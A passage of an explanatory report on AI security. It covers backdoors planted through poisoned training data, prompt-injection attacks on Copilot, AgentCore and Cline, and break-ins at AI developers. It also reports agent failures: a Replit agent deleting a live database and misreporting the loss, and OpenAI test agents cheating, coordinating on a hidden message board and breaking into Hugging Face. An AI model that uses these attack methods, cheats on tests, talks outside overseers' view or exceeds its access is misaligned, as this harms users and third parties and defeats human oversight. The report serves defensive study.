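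Even the chain measures only part of the reproduction number, the chance of transmission per meeting. The researchers decided who met whom, and nobody was there to notice and repair an infected agent. Most agents also started up with little to do and another agent waiting to talk, which probably made infection easier than it would be in real work. But the attackers had limited tools and little time, and a determined criminal could do better.

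Transmission rates varied so much with the conditions that giving a single rate would be misleading. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and put the attack in a post instead of a private message. The evolutionary method that had worked in the chain failed here. Agents trusted posts less, unrelated posts diluted the attack, and an infected agent's posts were too weak to infect other agents. They achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, using an installation script that overwrote the agent's soul file directly, as conventional malware would.

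The study also examined activity on the real Moltbook, which connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak. It found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. This is the closest the study comes to a field test, and the result matches that from the imitation network. It is weaker evidence about agents inside a company, which may have more reason to trust a message from a colleague than a post from a stranger.

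## Poisoned training data and break-ins at AI developers

A sabotaged model reaches every customer the developer ships it to, whereas an attack that spreads between agents has to succeed again at each one. A saboteur could plant text that the developer will later collect for training, or break into the developer's systems. Experiments show that planted text can create backdoors in small models. Several AI companies confirmed break-ins in 2026, but they described stolen data and contaminated software, not altered models.

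### How many documents it takes

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies assumed an attacker would control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

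The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

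The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data. Here Llama 3.1 8B was taught a harmful behaviour, answering dangerous requests whenever they came with the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

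The pretraining result may not carry over to commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, but those backdoors came from fine-tuning, not pretraining data.

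### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive clean post-training and work in an agent. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so he can change what the backdoor does long after the model's release.

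The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type during ordinary work. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

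| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results come from poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Fake chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% on the largest model with the file-path trigger. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out than transcripts, because they read like ordinary prose. Testing the finished agent wouldn't reveal much either, because without a trigger the poisoned agents almost never issued the command and did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

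However, the attack needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from only one training run. The researchers did not try smaller amounts with the file-path trigger. The widely quoted figure of 250 documents is therefore not a good estimate of how many are needed to hijack an agent.

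*SilentCall* (2026) describes a stealthier backdoor, in which an agent makes a hidden tool call while the user sees the usual reply. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the agent learned the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the sabotage easier to notice.

### Getting the text into the training set

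Attackers could try to get text into a developer's training data by posting it as comments on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this would work. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, 3.4% of pages had comments. About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying these rates suggests that a planted comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of pages.

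At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, or about 6,300 if they chose only pages with comments. Reaching the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would require trying nearly 13 million pages with comments. Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into stored copies of pages, so their estimated rate may be too high because it includes sites that would have blocked an automated poster. The estimate also relies on one developer's published filters.

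They then tested the effect on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, using text that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Post-training reduced this difference to 2.6 points. It had less effect on the smallest model, where the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

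After post-training, the effect shrank with model size in this study but grew with model size in Hu and colleagues' study. One study tested a brand preference and the other a command tied to a trigger, and the two teams used different post-training. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting the effect in models hundreds of times larger.

### Finding a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger. When prompted with the special markers of their chat format, backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the text that poisoned them. The scanner tests which of these fragments draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. An approximate match is often enough, because part of a trigger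 can activate the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also needs the model's weights, the file of learned numbers, so a customer who rents access to a closed model can't use it.

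Other methods look for signs of a backdoor without triggering it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor triggered by a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them activated the backdoor, but they would at least tell an investigator what subject to investigate.

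A backdoor is much easier to study once its trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Switching off certain features suppressed the planted behaviour, but the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose trigger, a Latin phrase, switches its output from English to French. Even deep in the model, probes for language still classified the triggered text as English. A monitor that looks for the bad behaviour itself may therefore not detect it until just before the model produces it.

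### Other ways in

Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights can remove the copy's safeguards. The thief can also use its internals to search for attacks in private, as Gu and colleagues did when they optimised their image for Agent Smith. The theft doesn't change the product, but the attacks may then work on every customer's agent.

Insiders can tamper with AI systems without breaking in. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, and that its commercial projects were unaffected. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then raised a political topic in unrelated conversations. The change affected the public product immediately but did not alter the model's weights.

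An intruder could also alter the code that trains or releases a model. Microsoft warns that malicious code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, though ordinary malware scanners can look for it. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might also infiltrate a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data. Their fine-tuning results suggest that the attacker wouldn't need to corrupt a large share of that data.

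### Confirmed break-ins in 2026

Several of the break-ins that AI companies confirmed in 2026 began with a compromised software package. OpenAI was affected twice. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that in one case, OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular package. Google attributed the Axios compromise to a North Korean group. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

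In May, malware from a different package reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates, which operating systems use to check that an app is genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and checked that nobody had altered its published software. It had begun adding stronger protections after the Axios incident, but the two devices did not have them yet.

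Attackers got into a code management system at the French developer Mistral and contaminated some of the software kits it releases for customers to connect to its models. An advisory from GitLab lists three affected versions of one kit. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes Mistral as saying that the attackers did not compromise its hosted services, user data or research environments. The hackers, a group called TeamPCP, offered to sell five gigabytes of source code that they said included code for training models.

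TeamPCP was also behind a breach at Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about what the intruders took. Another gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated whether the breach had exposed their training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These articles describe theft, but someone who can copy training data may also be able to change it.

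Intruders got closer to model development at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two attacks in October. In the second, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and ran their own program on them. They obtained datasets and billing records. Fireworks did not report any sabotage, but an attacker would need much the same access to tamper with a model.

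An AI model can also be the intruder. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) reports that in July, a model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop.

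| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The RAND report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report's security levels measure protection against theft, so a developer could guard its weights well and still train on poisoned text.

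Developers don't generally publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could give only a personal estimate of developers' levels. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new security standard was meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than states. That goal corresponds roughly to level 3, but it is not an audited result.

People disagree about whether a commercial developer could ever reach level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to get there, which implies that companies won't manage it soon by themselves. Optimists can point out that weights are large files and that developers increasingly keep them only inside data centres, where there are fewer exits to guard. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for such a data centre, but its stated aim is only a system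 that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

Sceptics doubt that any company can secure itself against a determined state. The draft standard itself assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known, and a company can't test its defences against methods it has never seen. Some secrets are also harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable training method.

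The Axios incident gives the sceptics some support. A group that Google links to North Korea got its code to run inside OpenAI's software-signing process by compromising Axios, a package that many other companies also used. As far as OpenAI could tell, the code did not reach its model weights, so the incident doesn't show that the best-protected systems would fail. For now, it is safer to assume that a state agency would succeed in breaking into a developer it made its priority.

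### Whether anyone has sabotaged a leading model

No public case shows that anyone has secretly sabotaged a leading commercial model during training. ByteDance's intern interfered with a research project, and the change to Grok affected its instructions rather than its training.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that attackers have never sabotaged a model. A good backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests, and the available scanners have a track record only on small models. An attacker with a valuable backdoor would also have good reason to leave it unused. If attackers had sabotaged three models and each case independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 73% chance of no reports.

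Attackers have easier options than planting a backdoor. The intruders at Mistral and Fireworks took things they could sell or use immediately, whereas a backdoor might take months to reach customers and might not survive post-training. That makes sabotage less attractive to criminals, but a state agency can wait longer for results.

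## Attacks on agents in use and on their software suppliers

Attackers can get quicker results by attacking the agents that companies already run, or the packages and add-ons those agents depend on, than by sabotaging a model. News reports about such attacks often mix demonstrations by researchers on accounts they controlled, attempted attacks outside a laboratory with no identified victim, and a few attacks with confirmed victims.

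A demonstration proves that an attack can work against a real product, though criminals may not have found it or may not need it. An attempt shows that somebody thought the attack worth trying. Only confirmed victims show harm, and most of those cases involve attacks that were easy to notice, since a quiet theft of data may never be discovered.

### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack that made Copilot leak that material. The attack began with a single email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click on anything.

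The email read like advice to a human colleague and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search retrieved the email. Its hidden instructions told Copilot to put sensitive text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, sending the text out in the request. Microsoft restricted which sites could supply images, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would forward the request.

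The attack could reach whatever Copilot could find for that employee. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, a score that reflects what an attacker could have done, and said that it had affected no customers.

EchoLeak exposed one employee's data at a time, but the AgentCorruption attack used one hijacked agent to gain access to many others. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, published the attack on 8 October 2026. It targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, use to run their agents.

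According to Cornelißen's *AgentCorruption* (2026), every AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where a metadata service provides temporary credentials for using other AWS services. The researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. This direct injection required only access to the chat, which a public chatbot gives to strangers.

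The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers continued from their own computer. Their access depended on the agent's role, the set of permissions attached to it. Although the agents ran in separate virtual machines, AWS's default role gave each one access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could therefore download other agents' code, read private conversations, call internal agents that were not meant to be public, and collect keys to connected services.

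The researchers also wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory to fetch new instructions from the researchers' server before every reply. These entries would have outlasted the stolen credentials, which expire within hours.

Zenity told AWS about the credentials on 25 December 2025 and about the default role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved new agents to a stricter version of the metadata service, which made the credentials harder to steal. AWS took between five and nine months to narrow the role, which Zenity found unchanged on 22 June and substantially narrower on 29 September. By then, an agent could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's central store.

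AWS does not consider any of this a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". A customer who read the documentation could have written a narrower role. But many customers keep the defaults, and AWS later decided to remove those permissions, which suggests that agents did not need them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found the defaults too broad and showed how the roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates could support a full attack chain.

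Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no sign that anyone used the attack outside research. But the route was already known by 2019, when an intruder at the bank Capital One obtained credentials from the same kind of metadata service and copied data on about 100 million people. AWS released the stricter version of the service for its ordinary virtual machines later that year, more than six years before it required that version for new agents on AgentCore.

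Other demonstrations had a narrower reach. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser that began with one comment planted on the social network X. The hijacked agent sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order on the victim's card. In July 2026, Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without having to deceive the model. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the assistant waited for a click before it ran certain built-in tasks, but it never checked that the user had made the click. Any other browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, this happened silently.

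### Attempts without a known victim

OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, has a public skills marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 ClawHub skills it had checked were malicious, and that 335 of those 341 came from one campaign. Many posed as tools, such as cryptocurrency trading aids. Their instructions told the user to install another program first, and on a Mac that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

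The program could reach everything on the user's computer. The 341 is a count of listings and doesn't measure how many people followed the instructions. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill, and the first real check came from an outside firm. OpenClaw responded by letting users report skills and scanning uploads for malware.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) mentions that 36% of the skills in Snyk's own study had security flaws. This wider count of bad skills needs careful reading because Snyk sells scanners for such flaws and most careless code is not an attack.

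Attackers also look for the servers behind agents. Zenity Labs reports that they are exploiting a known flaw in LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, to gain control of the whole server from a low-privilege account. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an AI agent found a decoy tool server that AWS had set up to look as if it offered cloud credentials. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the agent had picked out the tool that returned credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and then worked through 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including steps to keep its access.

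The target was a decoy, so no company lost anything, and a single case doesn't show how many real servers are attacked this way. The agent took an action about every eight seconds, which would leave a defender little time to respond. If an alert went unread for an hour, the intruder would have finished long before anyone saw it.

One attempt came from a supplier. In early December 2026, a Chinese developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that after about an hour, some queries began to return a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text included requests for the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which was needed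 to answer the queries.

The developer noticed and supplied nothing. To investigate, he repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, and the connection led to Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier. He ran his checks on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts.

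The company said they were meant to counter suspected automated abuse and to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal use. It said a high rate of requests had triggered the text, but the developer could trigger it with a single request. The company promised to stop returning countermeasures in the form of prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

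Whether this counts as an attack depends on how much weight one gives to motive. Alibaba Cloud had a security purpose, but the text was still an indirect prompt injection, and it asked for information the user had not agreed to share. A rule that an agent may trust replies from well-known suppliers would not have helped, because the certificate proved that the text came from Alibaba Cloud itself.

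### Attacks with confirmed victims

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Developers downloaded Nx more than four million times a week. Researchers named the attack s1ngularity after the label the attackers put on the data they stole.

The attackers got in through a flaw unrelated to AI. Nx used an automated job that inserted the title of a pull request (a proposed change to the code) into a command without checking it. An outsider could write a command as the title, and Nx's systems would run it. The maintainers had learned of the flaw days earlier and removed the job from the main branch, but an old branch still contained it. The attackers used that branch to steal the token that let them publish on npm.

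The malicious versions ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. The script used ordinary code to collect passwords and access tokens. It also looked for AI coding agents on the victim's computer and prompted them to search the disk for valuable files, such as cryptocurrency wallets. According to Snyk, it started Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q with settings that turned off their usual permission checks. It then posted the results in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

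A user reported the problem after about two hours, and npm removed the malicious versions about two hours later. GitHub disabled the public repositories the next morning, but other people could have copied their contents by then. Wiz, a cloud security firm, counted about 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked. The attackers then used stolen tokens to break into at least 480 GitHub accounts and make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

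Those figures measure the damage from the whole attack, and the agents probably caused only a small share of it. The ordinary code could reach the tokens that opened the 480 accounts. The agents gave the attackers a flexible search tool that was already installed, already had the user's access rights and looked like legitimate software.

Six months later, a better-known case also began with a title. Cline is an AI coding tool with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent that read each new bug report and wrote a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report, and the agent could run commands. The report's title went directly into the agent's prompt.

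The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes his tests on a copy of Cline's repository. In every attempt, a title disguised as an error message got the agent to install a package he had chosen. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted most indirect injections in Gray Swan's benchmark. Installing a package is a normal step in investigating a bug, which may be why the model complied.

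An attacker who controlled the bug-report agent could not publish software directly, because the agent's job had few permissions. But that job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later work, with the job that released Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker could plant altered files in the cache and wait for the release job to load them. The release job held publishing tokens, and the tokens for test versions also worked for the versions that ordinary users received.

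Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one working. A management page listed no active tokens, which seemed to confirm the repair. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold valid credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

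At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports that the security firm StepSecurity issued the first automated warning about 14 minutes after publication. If so, nearly all of the eight hours Cline took to publish a clean version came after that warning.

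The 4,000 in that headline is a count of downloads. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* attributes the estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours to StepSecurity. Fewer developers' computers may have been affected, because one machine can download a package several times, and automated systems that no developer uses can download it too. Some computers were certainly affected, because Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

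Each user suffered little harm. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and the official advisory rated the incident as low severity. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it can run commands and read files. An attacker who could send it instructions could have used it to spy on each machine, though nobody has shown that this attacker tried. The AI Incident Database still lists Cline's users among those harmed, which is reasonable because they received a powerful agent they had not asked for.

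The stolen token and the unauthorised release are certain, but that the intruder hijacked the agent through a bug-report title is a strong presumption. Accounts of the case usually treat that entry point as proven. Snyk, for example, writes that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that somebody had already tampered with the cache. He calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but does not claim to know that the intruder used it.

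If the tampering in those days did yield the tokens, the intruder may have been able to publish Cline's editor extensions for about a week before Cline replaced the tokens. Many of the extensions' users receive updates automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of an extension, so the damage stayed small largely because of the intruder's choice of target and payload. Cline has since stopped using cached files in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones. It also concluded that giving such an agent a command line is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

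State-backed groups are interested in the same suppliers. In June 2026, attackers compromised Mastra, an open-source framework for building agents. The attack has been attributed to North Korea, as has the Axios compromise. A framework is an attractive target because its code becomes part of the harness of every agent built on it.

### Which parts were new

Almost every attack that depended on an AI agent also exploited a weakness that security engineers had known about for years.

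| Case | Part that depended on an AI agent | Ordinary weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email | The browser loaded outside images automatically |
| AgentCorruption | A chat message made an agent hand over its credentials | One default role covered every agent in the region |
| OpenClaw skills | The add-ons were written for agents | Almost anyone could publish, without review |
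| Alibaba Cloud | An error message contained requests to the agent | The supplier sought data it did not need |
| s1ngularity | Malware had the victims' agents search their files | A job ran text from strangers as a command |
| Cline | An agent obeyed a bug-report title (presumed) | Shared cache, and an exposed token left active |

Better-trained models would have stopped some of these attacks. If Copilot and the Cline agent had ignored every planted instruction, EchoLeak would have failed and Cline's attacker would have needed another way in. But the attackers behind s1ngularity would still have had Nx's publishing token, and the fake click in Chrome would still have worked.

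Ordinary repairs would have done more to limit or prevent these attacks. If the role had been limited to one agent, AgentCorruption would have exposed only that agent. Without the shared cache, the hijacked bot at Cline could still have leaked the key to which its use of Claude was billed, but it could not have reached the publishing tokens. If Nx had also removed its faulty job from the old branch, the s1ngularity attackers could not have used it to get in.

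These cases probably make ordinary repairs, such as narrower roles and better-protected access tokens, look more effective than they are, because attacks become famous when one weak point exposes many others. Those repairs do little when an agent is tricked into sending a confidential figure to the wrong customer using only the access it needs for its job. An attack like that doesn't make the news and may leave no trace that anyone would recognise as an attack.

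Agents also let more people attempt an attack. Khan points out that reaching a company's release system used to require contributing code, taking over a maintainer's account or exploiting a mistake in the automated jobs. At Cline, it took a free GitHub account and a bug report in plain English. If a system includes an agent that will run commands for anyone who words the request the right way, attackers don't need to find a programming error.

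## Agent failures that crossed into other systems without an attacker

Agents have also destroyed data and broken into computers when nobody was attacking them. In ordinary commercial use, the known damage has mostly stayed inside the company that ran the agent. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise it.

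### Failures inside one company

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. He tried anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still describes the data loss as permanent.

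Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. An agent with access only to a test copy of the database could not have deleted the live one.

The cause of an outage at Amazon's AWS is disputed. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It also says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

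These accounts are partly compatible. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but according to Gizmodo, it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. The agent may well have chosen a drastic step that badly set permissions then allowed. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, and it has since required a second person to review access to production systems. The newspaper's sources also described a second AWS outage, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". That outage remains unconfirmed because the conflicting accounts come from anonymous employees and the company that sells the tool.

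### From a shared service to other companies

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability by having agents attack software in sandboxes. For these tests, it turns off many of the safeguards its products use so that the results show the most a model can do. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service, and many used the same credential for it.

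Some agents began using the package service as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and the internet access |
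| 26–27 June | Agents become administrators of the package service; staff investigate an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 9 July | An agent takes over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
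| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster; an alert starts the investigation that uncovers the rest |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also used a customer's account at another, unnamed company to store files. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, so the break-in at Hugging Face was an accident on OpenAI's part.

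The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden code from public material. But they believed that an automatic scorer would reject it unless they had used the intended weakness, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether they had used the intended weakness, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

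### How agents drew each other in

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% soon took part.

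Many of the agents judged that what they were doing was wrong. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Some did refuse. One called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and left, and others objected to particular tactics.

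The agents also divided up the work. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and some of those agents passed on parts of their jobs. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

Part of this was closer to a common-cause failure than to contagion. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so they had the same reason to cheat before they read any messages. But on 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to attack Hugging Face after one of them posted a method that worked, which is hard to explain without the board. The two effects are difficult to separate because the agents that found the board were mostly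 those already looking for a way to cheat.

The board also made the spread harder to stop than if the agents had passed private messages along a chain, because notes stayed on the board after the runs that produced them had ended. On 19 July, agents in another test, running on a different internal model, found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used the keys to become administrators again and then took control of the research cluster.

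Erasing the notes in early July helped only briefly, partly because OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for using improvised channels, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. It believes agents learned the habit from being trained to work together using an approved tool. A company that cleans up its servers after such an incident may therefore still have a model that will repeat the behaviour.

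### Fifty-four days

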